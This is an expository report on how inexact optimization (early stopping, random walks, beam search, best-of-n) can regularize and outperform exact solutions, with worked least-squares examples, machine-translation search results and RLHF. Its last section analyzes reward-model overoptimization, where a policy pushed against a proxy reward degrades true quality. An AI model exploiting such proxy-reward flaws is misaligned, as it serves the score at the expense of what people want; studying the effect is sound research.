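# When an approximate alignment objective beats the exact one it approximates

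## What exact and approximate mean, and how stopping short regularizes

To train a machine-learning model, designers choose a formula, such as a loss to minimize or a reward to maximize, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to improve the formula's value on a set of data. Researchers in AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend, usually justify a training method by its formula. For example, if the reward represents human approval, people should prefer a model with a higher reward. But training almost never reaches the formula's best value, because it stops after some number of steps, examines only a few of the possible answers, or follows noisy estimates of the direction to move in. In some cases the resulting approximate solution behaves better than the exact one would, although engineers tend to treat the shortfall as a defect that more computing power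 would remove.

In this report, the *target* is what the designers want, such as answers that people would judge good. Usually nobody can compute it directly. The *objective* is the formula that stands in for the target. The *exact solution* is what a perfect solver would return for that objective on the available data. An *inexact solver* is any procedure that returns something else, because of limited search, few steps, noise or bias.

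### Three gaps

A trained model can fall short of the target in three ways. The objective gap arises when the objective differs from the target, so that even unlimited data and a perfect solver would produce the wrong model. The sampling gap arises because the designers have only a finite sample, and the model that fits it best is not the one that would fit all possible data best. The solver gap is the difference between the exact solution for the sample and the model the training run returns.

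Write T(m) for how well a model m does on the target, and consider four models: the *best* one for the target, the *ideal* one for the objective on all possible data, the *exact* solution on the sample, and the *trained* model. Then

T(best) − T(trained) = [T(best) − T(ideal)] + [T(ideal) − T(exact)] + [T(exact) − T(trained)]

because the middle terms cancel. The brackets are the objective, sampling and solver gaps, in that order. An inexact solver beats the exact one when the last bracket is negative. But the left side can never be negative, since no model does better on the target than the best one. So the solver gap can sink below zero only as far as the other two together rise above it. If the objective matched the target and the data were unlimited, the exact solution would already be the best model and no shortcut could improve on it. An inexact solver can therefore win on the target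 in one way only, by making an error that offsets errors in the objective or the sample, and the size of those errors caps the size of the win.

This only lists the errors and gives no reason to expect them to cancel. A solver's error could just as well add to the others. Anyone who claims that inexactness helped needs to explain what was wrong with the objective or the sample, and why the solver's error went in the opposite direction.

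Bottou and Bousquet make a similar split in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*. They divide a learner's excess error into approximation error (the limits of the family of functions it can choose from), estimation error (the finite sample) and optimization error (stopping the solver at some tolerance). Their approximation error differs from the objective gap because they treat the loss itself as what matters. They also tolerate inexactness for a different reason, to save computing time. When computing time is limited, a less precise solver can process more examples, and the extra data can reduce error by more than the lost precision adds. In their analysis, stochastic gradient descent, which updates the model on one random example at a time, is among the worst optimizers but gives some of the best learning. When data are scarce and time is plentiful, Bottou and Bousquet would reduce the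 optimization error to zero. It is more surprising when the less precise solver learns better from the same data with no time limit.

### A worked example

Least squares, the standard way to fit a line or plane to data, is simple enough to show such a case in full. The model has two weights, and the loss is the average squared difference between predictions and observations. The loss rises steeply as the first weight moves away from its best value (curvature 1) and hardly at all as the second one does (curvature 0.01). When the curvature is low, the data contain little information about the weight, so noise can shift its estimate a long way. Suppose the true weights are (1, 0.3), and the exact fit has variance 0.01 in the first weight and 1 in the second because of noise.

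The exact fit is right on average, so its expected squared error equals its variance, 0.01 + 1 = 1.01. Nearly all of that comes from the weak direction, where the true weight is 0.3 and the estimate is typically off by about 1.

Now run gradient descent, which starts with both weights at zero and repeatedly steps downhill on the loss. With step size 1, each step removes a fraction λ of the remaining distance to the exact fit, where λ is the curvature. After t steps a fraction (1−λ)^t of the distance remains, and the weight equals the exact fit multiplied by

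1 − (1−λ)^t.

In the strong direction the first step covers the whole distance. In the weak direction each step covers one percent of what is left, and ten steps bring the weight to 9.6% of the exact fit. A shrunken estimate has two sources of error. If f is the shrinkage factor, w the true weight and v the variance of the exact fit, the expected squared error is

(1−f)²w² + f²v,

where the first term is the price of shrinking the truth and the second is the noise that survives. For the weak direction this gives 0.904² × 0.3² + 0.096² × 1, or about 0.074 + 0.009. Adding 0.01 for the strong direction makes 0.093, less than a tenth of the exact fit's error.

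The objective gap is zero because least squares would recover the true weights from unlimited data. The sampling gap is 1.01. The solver gap of −0.92 offsets most of it because stopping early limits fitting in the direction where the noise is worst.

The result reverses if the true weights are (1, 3), with the same data quality and the same ten steps. Shrinking the weak weight then adds 0.904² × 3² = 7.36 to the error, for a total of about 7.4, while the exact fit's error is still 1.01. Stopping after ten steps beats the exact fit only when the true weak weight is smaller than about 1.1 in absolute value.

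| Training | Share of the exact fit kept in the weak direction | Error if the truth is (1, 0.3) | Error if the truth is (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 0.10 | 0.09 | 7.38 |
| 100 steps | 0.63 | 0.42 | 1.62 |
| 229 steps | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Exact fit | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.01 |

Whether the true weak weight is 0.3 or 3, stopping at the right step beats the exact fit. The best stopping point comes after nine steps for a weight of 0.3 and after 229 for a weight of 3, where the gain is small. The training loss falls at every step in both cases, so you can't use it to tell which case applies. Choosing when to stop requires other information, such as the error on held-out data or a prior belief about how large the weights are.

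The gap between the exact fit and the ten-step fit depends on how error is measured. Squared weight error counts both directions equally, while prediction error multiplies the squared error in each direction by its curvature. The exact fit has a prediction error of 0.020. Ten steps give 0.011 when the truth is (1, 0.3) and 0.084 when it is (1, 3). In each case, the same fit has the lower error under both measures, but the gap is smaller for prediction error.

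### The penalty inside a stopping time

In statistics, regularization means deliberately preferring some solutions over others that fit the data as well or better. *Sharp Risk Bounds for Early-Stopping in Gaussian Linear Regression* (2025) makes the usual distinction between explicit regularization, which changes the objective by adding a penalty or a constraint, and implicit regularization, which comes from the solver and leaves the objective unchanged. Early stopping is the common example of the implicit kind.

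The best-known explicit penalty for least squares is ridge regression, which adds k times the sum of the squared weights to the loss and then solves the new problem exactly. Its effect is also a shrinkage factor in each direction. Side by side:

- early stopping after t steps: 1 − (1−λ)^t
- ridge regression with penalty k: λ/(λ+k)

Both factors are close to 1 where the curvature is high and close to 0 where it is low, and they roughly agree when k = 1/t. In the example, ridge with k = 0.1 keeps 9.1% of the exact fit in the weak direction. Its total error is 0.099 when the true weights are (1, 0.3) and 7.5 when they are (1, 3). The explicit penalty therefore reproduces the gain and the failure of early stopping, because both methods assume that weights are small wherever the data are uninformative.

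*A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) studies gradient descent with infinitely small steps, where the factor becomes 1 − e^(−λt). It proves that the expected squared weight error of early stopping is never more than 1.69 times that of ridge with penalty 1/t, at any stopping time and for any set of features. The proof uses two inequalities. With x = λt, early stopping removes a fraction e^(−x) of the true weights, which is never more than the fraction 1/(1+x) that ridge removes, so the first error term is never worse. The fraction that early stopping keeps is at most 1.2985 times what ridge keeps, and squaring this gives 1.69 for the noise term. In a simulation with 500 observations and 1,000 features, the two methods were much closer than the bound requires, and their errors at their best settings differed by less than half a percent.

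Ali and colleagues also proved something stronger than resemblance. Provided the step size is below one over the largest curvature, every iterate of gradient descent is the exact and unique solution of a least-squares problem with a quadratic penalty, and the penalty relaxes as the steps accumulate. For a step size of 1 the penalty in a direction with curvature λ is

λ / ((1−λ)^(−t) − 1).

At ten steps, this penalty is 0.095 on the weak weight. The strong direction is exactly at the edge of the condition, where the penalty is zero. Adding the penalty to the loss and minimizing the sum exactly would give the ten-step answer. The ten-step run is therefore an exact solution to the penalized loss, even though it only approximately minimizes the stated objective.

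*Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) presents a method for inferring the unstated penalty from a trained model. For a linear regression stopped at step 500, minimizing the loss plus the inferred penalty gave the early-stopped weights.

Whether it is better to stop early or add an explicit penalty remains an open question, and two recent results seem at first to disagree. *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) proves that, when the linear model is correct and the features meet a standard regularity condition, gradient descent with a matching stopping time is never worse than ridge by more than a constant factor. On some problems, ridge is far worse even at its best setting, by a margin that grows with the sample size. The two-weight example partly shows how this can happen. Ridge with k = 0.1 shrinks the strong weight by 9%, although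 the data determine it well, while gradient descent does not shrink it. Even at its best setting, ridge has an error of 0.097 in this example, compared with 0.093 for ten steps of gradient descent.

Stark and Steinberger (2025), in *Implicit vs. explicit regularization for high-dimensional gradient descent*, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They assumed that the true weights are random and spread evenly over all directions. Ridge with the right penalty is then the benchmark, and early stopping on the plain loss falls slightly short of it except in degenerate cases. Gradient descent on the plain loss reduces the error at first, then increases it as the fit absorbs noise. When they ran it on the loss with the right penalty instead, every further step reduced the error.

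The results are compatible, because ridge can be somewhat better within a constant factor. Stark and Steinberger also note that their theorems fail when the true weights line up with the leading direction of the data, which is where ridge's penalty does little good. Their finding that the U shape vanishes is more useful for explaining a training method. Once the objective contains a good penalty, a solver's error has nothing left to offset in the sampling gap, and solving exactly is better again. Adding an explicit penalty and training for longer therefore tests what early stopping was doing.

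The correspondence is looser outside least squares. *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis* (2025) gives a general way to relate an optimizer's steps to explicit penalties, but with coarser bounds. Wu and colleagues report that, for any smooth convex loss, the weights along gradient descent's path differ from those of the penalized solutions by a factor between 0.585 and 3.415 in length and by at most 45 degrees in direction. This guarantee doesn't apply to language models, because a neural network's loss is not convex in its weights, so the evidence for them has to come from experiments.

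### Random walks that solve a regularized problem

Early stopping is one of many shortcuts. In *Implementing regularization implicitly via approximate eigenvector computation*, Mahoney and Orecchia (2010) studied a quite different computation, finding an eigenvector, and asked which regularized objective an approximation algorithm for it solves exactly.

They study a graph, a set of nodes connected by edges. A matrix called the normalized Laplacian, L, encodes the edges. Its leading nontrivial eigenvector gives each node a number, and strongly connected nodes tend to get similar numbers, so analysts use it to rank nodes or split a network into communities. Formally, it is the unit vector x that minimizes xᵀLx, excluding a trivial solution that reflects only how well connected each node is. Computing it exactly takes a lot of computation on a graph the size of the web, so practitioners instead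 start from some initial vector, let it spread along the edges like heat or a random walker, and stop before it settles. The process would reach the exact eigenvector in the limit, but stopping early gives a blend that still contains other eigenvectors and traces of the starting point.

To find the hidden objective, Mahoney and Orecchia replaced the single vector x with a probability distribution over unit vectors, which a matrix X summarizes. The quantity to minimize becomes the trace of LX, the average of xᵀLx over the distribution. Without a penalty the change is harmless, because the best distribution puts everything on the exact eigenvector. Then they added a penalty F(X)/η that discourages such concentration. Each of three popular shortcuts turned out to compute the exact optimum, up to scaling, for one choice of F:

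- the heat kernel, which spreads charge as heat spreads, corresponds to an entropy penalty;
- PageRank, a random walk that sometimes jumps to a random node, corresponds to a log-determinant penalty;
- a lazy random walk, which sometimes stays put and halts after a set number of steps, corresponds to a matrix p-norm penalty.

In the heat-kernel case, the derivative of the entropy penalty is log X, so setting the derivative of the whole objective to zero gives log X = η(cI − L), where I is the identity matrix and c is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. X is therefore proportional to exp(−ηL), the heat kernel after time η. A longer diffusion corresponds to a weaker penalty, as do more gradient steps in least squares.

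The theorem identifies the penalty but doesn't show that the penalized answer is closer to the truth. Mahoney and Orecchia's intuition is that the graph is one noisy sample from a wider population, and that stopping the computation after about three steps may approximate the population's eigenvector better than the sample's exact eigenvector does. The solver gap would then offset a sampling gap. This is plausible, but it depends on the kind of noise.

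Mahoney (2012), in *Approximate Computation and Implicit Regularization for Very Large-scale Data Analysis*, made the general argument that approximate computation can regularize by itself, so an approximate algorithm may be both faster and better than one that solves the same problem exactly. His condition, "depending on the details of the situation", is as important as the claim.

One of Mahoney's case studies, on finding tight clusters in a large network, isn't backed by a theorem. The objective is to minimize conductance, which is roughly the weight of the edges leaving a cluster relative to the weight of the edges attached to it. Finding the true minimum is intractable, so people use approximations. On a network that links authors to their papers, a method based on network flows generally found clusters with lower conductance, but a spectral method, which works from eigenvectors, generally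 found clusters that looked nicer. Their nodes were closer together and better connected to each other relative to their connections outside the cluster. This could mean that conductance was the wrong objective, but Mahoney answers that any replacement would probably be intractable too and would need an approximation with its own bias. That is a fair answer, but the case doesn't fully support the slogan, because niceness is itself a proxy and the comparison includes no downstream task on which the nicer clusters did better.

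*Precise expressions for random projections* (Dereziński, Liao and colleagues, 2020) later made the claim more precise for another shortcut, sketching, which compresses a big least-squares problem into a few random combinations of its rows. It showed that the smallest weights that solve the compressed problem, averaged over the random compression, nearly equal the ridge solution of the full problem. The strength of the equivalent penalty depends on the size of the sketch and the structure of the data, and smaller sketches give heavier penalties. The result covers only the average, and the solutions from individual sketches will scatter around it.

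### The objective in alignment

In the training of language models, part of the regularization is explicit. The formula behind it has the same shape as the heat kernel.

A language model assigns a probability π(y|x) to every possible response y to a prompt x. Researchers call π a *policy*. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to adjust a policy toward human preferences. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists four stages: fine-tuning on example answers, collecting preference data, fitting a reward model, and fine-tuning the policy by reinforcement learning. The policy from the first stage usually serves as the *reference policy*, π_ref.

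The preference data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a human label for the preferred one. To turn them into scores, researchers commonly assume the Bradley-Terry model, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set it out. Each response has a hidden reward r(x, y), and

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), with σ(z) = 1/(1+e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred, and a response whose reward is higher by 1 has a 73% chance of being preferred. A *reward model* is a network that learns r from the labels. Training minimizes the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where y_w is the winning response and y_l the losing one.

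Even this modest objective can have a bad exact solution. Suppose people prefer one answer to another 70% of the time, and the data contain a single comparison, which the favorite won. The loss keeps falling as the reward difference grows, so there is no finite optimum, and the fitted preference approaches 100%. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the same loss for linear models with more parameters than examples and with noisy labels. Without early stopping, the weights grow to infinity, and the predicted probabilities stay wrong however much data one adds while parameters still outnumber examples. With a suitable stopping time, the predicted probabilities approach the true ones. The theorem uses the true weights to choose that time, so it proves that a good stopping point exists but doesn't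 provide a way to find it in practice.

With a reward model in hand, the last stage adjusts the policy. Maximizing the reward alone would invite trouble, so the objective includes a penalty on the *KL divergence* from the reference policy. For a given prompt,

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)].

It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they part; with natural logarithms its unit is the nat. The KL-regularized objective is to maximize

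J(π) = E[r(x, y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref),

where the expectation E is over responses from π and β > 0 sets the strength of the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-reward answers. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) adds that the penalty makes the problem well-posed. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026), β is simply the control on how far the policy may drift.

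This objective has an exact solution in closed form:

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all possible responses. Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, derives it with a Lagrange multiplier and reads it as a Bayesian update, with the reference policy as the prior and exp(r/β) in the role of the evidence. A little algebra gives another route. Substituting π* into the objective turns it into

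J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π*).

The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second reaches its maximum of zero when π equals π*. The inexactness of any policy a training run returns can therefore be measured by its shortfall from the objective's maximum, which equals β times the policy's KL divergence from π*.

The exact solution π* can change sharply with β. Suppose the reference policy gives one answer a probability of 1% and another 99%, and the reward model scores the rare answer one point higher. With β = 0.5, π* raises the rare answer's probability to about 7%, at a KL divergence of 0.08 nats. With β = 0.1, the probability rises to 99.6%, at 4.6 nats. If the extra point is a mistake by the reward model, the exact solution at β = 0.1 produces the overrated answer almost every time.

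Nobody computes π* directly for a real language model, because Z(x) sums over every possible response. As Fan notes, practical algorithms such as PPO and GRPO (two reinforcement learning methods that limit the size of each update) optimize surrogates that only approximate J. Rafailov and colleagues inverted the closed form to express the reward in terms of the policy, which yields a loss directly on preference pairs. In either approach, training normally starts from the reference policy, much as gradient descent started from zero in the least-squares example. Stopping early therefore tends to keep the policy near π_ref, separately from the penalty weighted by β. If the finished policy is close to π_ref, the cause may be the penalty, early stopping, or both.

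The reward model's mistakes about human preferences also belong to different gaps at different stages. While the reward model is being trained, they belong to the sampling gap, because they come partly from the finite set of comparisons. Once policy training begins, the reward model is a fixed part of the formula, so the same mistakes belong to the objective gap. More prompts and optimization steps will not reduce them, and a better solver will find them sooner.

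## Machine translation: beam search against exact search

Machine translation allows an unusually direct comparison because researchers have computed the exact solution for real models. The inexact solver here is beam search, which runs after training, when the model translates.

A neural translation model gives every possible translation y of a source sentence x a probability. It builds this up one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), and a special end symbol finishes the sentence. The log-probability of the whole translation is a sum over its tokens:

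log P(y|x) = Σ_t log P(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_{t−1}).

Decoding usually aims to find the translation with the highest probability under the trained model, known as the mode. The model is a fixed part of this objective, so its mistakes count toward the objective gap, and the solver gap depends only on the search.

### Two ways to search

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more possible 20-token translations than atoms in the observable universe, so translation systems use beam search. A beam search of width 10 extends the empty sentence with every token in the vocabulary, keeps the ten most probable results, extends each of those, and again keeps the ten most probable. It stops when the most probable of the ten ends with the end symbol. Greedy search is the special case of width 1. Beam search discards a translation whose opening words rank eleventh or lower, even if the full translation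 would have been more probable than the one it returns.

Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found a way to search exactly. Log-probabilities are negative, so adding a token always lowers a translation's score. Beam search first finds one complete translation, and its score becomes the lower bound. A depth-first search then extends one partial translation at a time and drops it once its score falls below the bound, since adding tokens can't raise the score. Each better complete translation raises the bound. The method is too slow for practical use, but it is guaranteed to find the mode, the model's most probable translation.

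They applied it to 2,169 English-German news sentences with Transformer base, a standard network. They measured quality with BLEU, which compares the output with a human reference translation on a scale from 0 to 100. BLEU computes the share of the output's single words that also occur in the reference, along with the shares for sequences of two, three and four words, and takes the geometric mean of the four. If the output's total length c is less than the reference's total length r, BLEU multiplies this mean by a brevity penalty, exp(1 − r/c). A search error is a sentence for which the algorithm fails to find the mode.

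| Search | BLEU | Search errors | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam, width 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty, containing only the end symbol. This happened for almost every sentence longer than 40 tokens. Other architectures had the same problem, although the rate fell to 25.8% for a larger, highly tuned Transformer. Greedy search makes more search errors than beam search and scores a point lower, so more search errors do not always improve translation.

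### The length preference

The empty translation scores highest because each token in a long sentence lowers the total log-probability a little. *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs* (Shi, Xiao and Knight, 2020) gives typical figures for a German-English model. The end symbol has a log-probability of −9.41 as the first token, a chance of about 1 in 12,000. The reference translation averages about −0.51 per token, so a 20-token sentence totals −10.2, or about 1 in 27,000. Exact search compares these totals and returns the empty translation. A narrow beam compares candidates after the first token and drops the end symbol, because plausible opening words have much higher log-probabilities at that point.

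Stahlberg and Byrne checked the role of length by constraining the exact search. When they required translations to be at least a quarter as long as the source sentence, many were still less than half as long, so the bias favors short translations in general. They then forced exact search to match the length of the beam's output for each sentence. Constrained searches take longer, and these results cover only 48.3% of the test set. Beam search also scores higher on that subset than on the full test set.

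| Search on the subset | BLEU | Length relative to reference |
|---|---|---|
| Beam, width 10 | 37.0 | 1.00 |
| Exact | 27.2 | 0.74 |
| Exact, at the beam's length | 37.0 | 1.00 |
| Exact, at the reference's length | 37.9 | 1.01 |
| Beam, width 10, length-normalized | 36.3 | 1.03 |
| Exact, length-normalized | 36.4 | 1.03 |

Fixing the length closes the whole gap of 9.8 points. BLEU's formula points the same way. At a relative length of 0.74 the brevity penalty is about 0.70, and dividing it out of exact search's 27.2 leaves about 38.6, slightly more than the beam's score. The words that exact search produced matched the reference about as well as the beam's did, but there were too few of them. (Short outputs can also skip the difficult words, which flatters them a little.)

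Length normalization, which divides a translation's log-probability by its length, makes the same preference explicit. With it, exact search scores 36.4 and beam search 36.3, so the solver's error no longer helps. Something similar happened in least squares when the loss included a suitable penalty. Both scores are slightly below the 37.0 of beam search without normalization, which Stahlberg and Byrne take as a sign that normalization doesn't fix the underlying modeling problem. They may be right, but a difference of 0.6 points on half of one test set is weak evidence.

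### Does even information explain the beam?

Meister, Vieira and Cotterell (2020), in *If Beam Search is the Answer, What was the Question?*, looked for a deeper reason. They wrote beam search as the exact solution of a penalized objective,

log P(y|x) − λR(y),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty R. Their penalty uses surprisal, the negative log-probability u_t of the token at step t. For greedy search, R adds up the squared difference between each u_t and the smallest surprisal available at that step. It is zero only if every token is the most probable next one. As λ grows without limit, the exact solution therefore becomes greedy search's output. A similar penalty on sets of partial translations gives beam search.

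On its own, this theorem only redescribes the algorithm. The penalty is defined by the choices greedy search would make, so a strong enough penalty will force those choices, and one could write such a penalty for any deterministic search rule, good or bad. The entropy penalty that Mahoney and Orecchia found to be implicit in the heat kernel is more informative because it has a meaning independent of the algorithm.

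Meister and colleagues also make the testable claim that beam search might work because it favors text that spreads information evenly over a sentence. Psycholinguists have proposed that speakers prefer to spread information this way, which is called the uniform information density hypothesis. An empty translation is extremely uneven because all its surprisal is in one token. Suppose R is the sum of squared surprisals, another of their penalties. With the figures from Shi and colleagues, the empty translation has a penalty of 9.41², or about 89, while a sentence of 20 tokens with a surprisal of 0.51 each has a penalty of about 5. The full sentence then scores higher than the empty one if λ, the weight on the penalty, exceeds about 0.01.

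Penalties for uneven surprisal do prevent the loss of quality at large beam widths. On 1,000 English-French sentences, plain beam search fell from 36.4 BLEU at width 5 to 14.7 at width 500, while every modified objective in the comparison stayed above 35. But ordinary length normalization was one of those objectives, so the result doesn't show that evenness made the difference. The penalties that measure evenness most directly, such as the variance of the surprisals, did worst among those Meister and colleagues designed or borrowed. The researchers suggest that the others did better because they also penalize high surprisal. They also report a strong correlation between even surprisal and BLEU, but a translation that stops too early scores badly on both, so the correlation can't separate the effect of evenness from that of length.

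*On the Depth between Beam Search and Exhaustive Search for Text Generation* (Jinnai, Morimura and Honda, 2023) partly separates the two explanations by letting beam search look a few tokens ahead before choosing what to keep. Looking two tokens ahead gave the best BLEU overall, although the surprisals became less even. Looking up to three tokens ahead barely changed the length of the output, whereas widening the beam shortened it. The sample was only 100 sentences, but the result suggests that a more exact search can help as long as it doesn't shorten the translations. Evenness may play some part, but the simpler explanation, that the beam blocks a very improbable early ending, accounts for most of the gain.

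### Is the model at fault?

Beam search arguably just hides a defect in the model, since a good translation model would never rate an empty output highest. Shi and colleagues traced part of the defect to training. They had removed all empty translations from their English-German data, yet with a beam of width 512 the German-English model returned empty translations for 52.5% of 200 test sentences. One cause was label smoothing, which trains the model to give wrong tokens a little probability and so lowers the probability of every step in a correct translation. Without label smoothing, the rate was 43%. The larger cause was the use of one end symbol for sentences of every length, which lets the model assign probability to lengths that never occur in the data. When they gave each length its own end symbol, only 2.5% of the outputs were empty.

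The effect of a wider beam also depends on the task. In *Uncertainty Determines the Adequacy of the Mode and the Tractability of Decoding*, Stahlberg, Kulikov and Kumar (2022) trained the same architecture to translate and to correct grammar. Translation quality peaked at a beam width of 4 and then dropped sharply. In grammar correction, quality leveled off without dropping, and beams wider than 10 made no search errors. A sentence has many good translations but few good corrections, so in translation the probability is split among more good answers.

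Stahlberg and Kumar (2022), in *Jam or Cream First?*, changed the model to allow for more than one correct translation. A standard output layer, the softmax, makes the probabilities of all next tokens add up to one. If it gives equal probability to two equally good words at each of 20 steps, each resulting translation has a probability of at most 0.5²⁰, about one in a million. Their method, SCONES, instead estimates separately for each token the probability that it could continue a valid translation, so several tokens can have probabilities near one. The loss has one term that raises the probability of the reference token and another, weighted by α, that lowers the probabilities of all other tokens. A small α reduces the penalty on alternatives that may also be correct.

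| Model and search | German to English | English to German | Lithuanian to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, beam of width 4 | 39.6 | 39.4 | 26.9 |
| Softmax, exact | 23.7 | 15.6 | 14.2 |
| SCONES (α = 0.2), beam of width 4 | 39.3 | 38.9 | 27.9 |
| SCONES (α = 0.2), exact | 39.1 | 37.2 | 25.6 |

The reply is largely right, since exact search recovers most of its loss when the model represents ambiguity better. But exact search still trails the beam in all six translation directions that Stahlberg and Kumar tested, and the settings with the best beam scores did not produce the best modes. With α = 0.5, the beam reached 40.3 BLEU from German to English. Someone who chose α by beam BLEU would get a model that still translates better with some search errors.

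Even a model that matched its data perfectly could have a bad text as its mode. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, imagine a paper with 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts and a data set in which a fraction ε of the examples are bad, split equally among ten texts. Each good abstract has probability (1−ε)/2¹⁰⁰ and each bad text ε/10, so a bad text becomes the mode once ε exceeds about 8 × 10⁻³⁰. If one example in a trillion were bad, the model's mode would be useless, but random samples from it would almost never include a bad text.

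Eikema and Aziz (2020), in *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, blame the rule of choosing the mode, the single most probable translation. They found that a translation model's distribution reproduces many statistics of real translations, but its most probable outputs hold so little of the total probability that the mode is close to arbitrary. They recommend minimum Bayes risk decoding, which chooses the translation with the highest expected quality under the whole distribution. Whether one blames the model or the rule, the error lies in the gap between the objective and translation quality, and beam search compensates for it by not fully optimizing the objective.

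### The most probable outputs of newer models

Yoshida and colleagues also ran exact search on language models with 7 billion parameters. For LLaMA-7B, which was not trained to follow instructions, the mode was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 prompts. For Alpaca and Guanaco, two versions fine-tuned on complete answers, the rates were 16% and 7.7%. Most of LLaMA's non-empty modes were responses to factual questions that have only one correct answer, which fits the ambiguity account.

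More recent work mostly moves toward the mode without reaching it. Power sampling draws whole answers with probability proportional to p(y|x)^α, where p is the model's own distribution and a larger α favors likelier answers. This distribution exactly solves the KL-regularized objective with reward log p and KL weight β, where α = 1 + 1/β. According to *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025), the method matched and sometimes beat reinforcement learning on single attempts at reasoning problems, without further training. High probability can therefore be a good guide when a question has a definite answer.

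The best α depends on the question. Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026) proved in *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning* that the chance P of a correct answer changes with α at the rate P(1−P)δ, where δ is the average log-probability of correct answers minus that of incorrect ones. Because δ changes as α grows, accuracy can rise and then fall. In a trial on 20 mathematics problems, one needed α = 16, others peaked at intermediate values, and the best single setting for all 20 was α = 2.

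Sharpening can also hurt a later step, such as a majority vote. In *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, Yang, Sun and Ma (2026) combined power sampling at α = 4 with a majority vote over several answers, and accuracy fell in seven of nine settings, by up to 18.5 points. Several moderately probable solutions may lead to the same correct answer, and sharpening can make one highly probable wrong solution outweigh them all.

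In *Calibrating Translation Decoding with Quality Estimation on LLMs*, Wu, Lei and Monz (2025) corrected the objective itself by training large language models so that the probability of a translation correlates with its estimated quality. Training on 2,000 examples per language direction was enough to improve decoding substantially.

Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, compared a weak and a better objective under the same search. They ran beam search over whole reasoning steps on 5,975 questions with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. When the steps were scored by the models' own confidence, widening the beam from 1 to 4 left one model's results unchanged and lowered the others' by 3.9 and 5.4 points. When a separately trained network scored the steps, all three gained, by 3.4 to 8.9 points. Their explanation assumes that one correct candidate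 competes with n−1 wrong ones and that every score contains random noise of size σ. The largest noise among the wrong candidates is about σ√(2 log(n−1)), so wider search becomes unreliable when this exceeds the correct candidate's true lead. A lead of 2.33σ allows reliable search over about 16 candidates, and a lead much smaller than σ allows only about two.

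## Training on a learned reward: stopping before the maximum

RLHF also optimizes a fixed objective that contains errors, the reward model's score. This score approximates human judgment, which is too expensive to collect at every step of training. Researchers had often seen answers get worse when they optimized the score too far, but they had few careful measurements because human judgments were so expensive.

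### The rise and fall of the gold reward

To avoid the cost of human labels, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They treated its score, the *gold reward*, as the truth and used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels and optimized GPT-3 policies against a smaller model's score, the *proxy reward*. The proxy reward kept rising, while the gold reward rose at first and then fell, an effect they call *overoptimization*.

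They used two solvers, PPO and best-of-n sampling. They switched off PPO's KL penalty in all but one set of experiments. Best-of-n sampling involves no training. It generates n answers from the initial policy and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. The KL divergence between its output and the initial policy is log n − (n−1)/n, which is 5.9 nats for n = 1,000.

With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold reward R followed two laws:

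- best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The initial policy has R = 0. The coefficient α measures how much the proxy helps at first, and β measures how quickly its errors offset that gain. (This β is a fitted coefficient, not the weight on the KL penalty.) Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n law from data up to n = 1,000 and then confirmed it up to n = 60,000.

For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold reward under best-of-n peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2, or 4 nats, and returns to zero at d = 4, or 16 nats.

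| Samples n | KL (nats) | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.00 | 0.00 |

The last row lies far outside the range anyone tested. The curve is flat near its peak, so drawing 1,000 samples instead of the optimal 147 loses only 5% of the gain.

The peak comes at log d = α/β − 1 under the reinforcement learning law. The same two coefficients would put it at a KL of about 400 nats, but Gao and colleagues fitted the coefficients separately for each method, so they are not comparable across methods. They found that PPO used far more KL than best-of-n for the same gain. Best-of-n stays near the initial policy, whereas each PPO step starts from the result of the last one, and without a penalty the KL grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. KL is therefore a poor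 scale for comparing how hard two methods have optimized. When they plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and PPO reached a somewhat higher peak.

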